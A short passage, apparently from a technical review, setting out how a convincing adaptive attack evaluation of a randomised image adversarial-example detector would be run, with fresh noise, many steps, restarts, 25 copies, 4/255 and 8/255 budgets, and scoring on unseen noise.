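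A convincing test would use new noise at every step, hundreds or thousands of small steps, and several restarts, some of them starting from the images the standard attack produced. It would attack the full detector with 25 copies, in both directions and at both 4/255 and 8/255. If the test measures AUROC, the attack should also reward a small MAD, because the bonus then affects the result.

The test should score the finished images with noise the attacker hasn't seen. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that an attacker facing a random defence does better to maximise the expected loss than to look for an image that fools the system once. Its results suggest that AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, is ineffective against such defences, so passing AutoAttack would not be enough to show robustness. Reporting results for the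 median alone under the same attacks would show whether the stability bonus adds any robustness.
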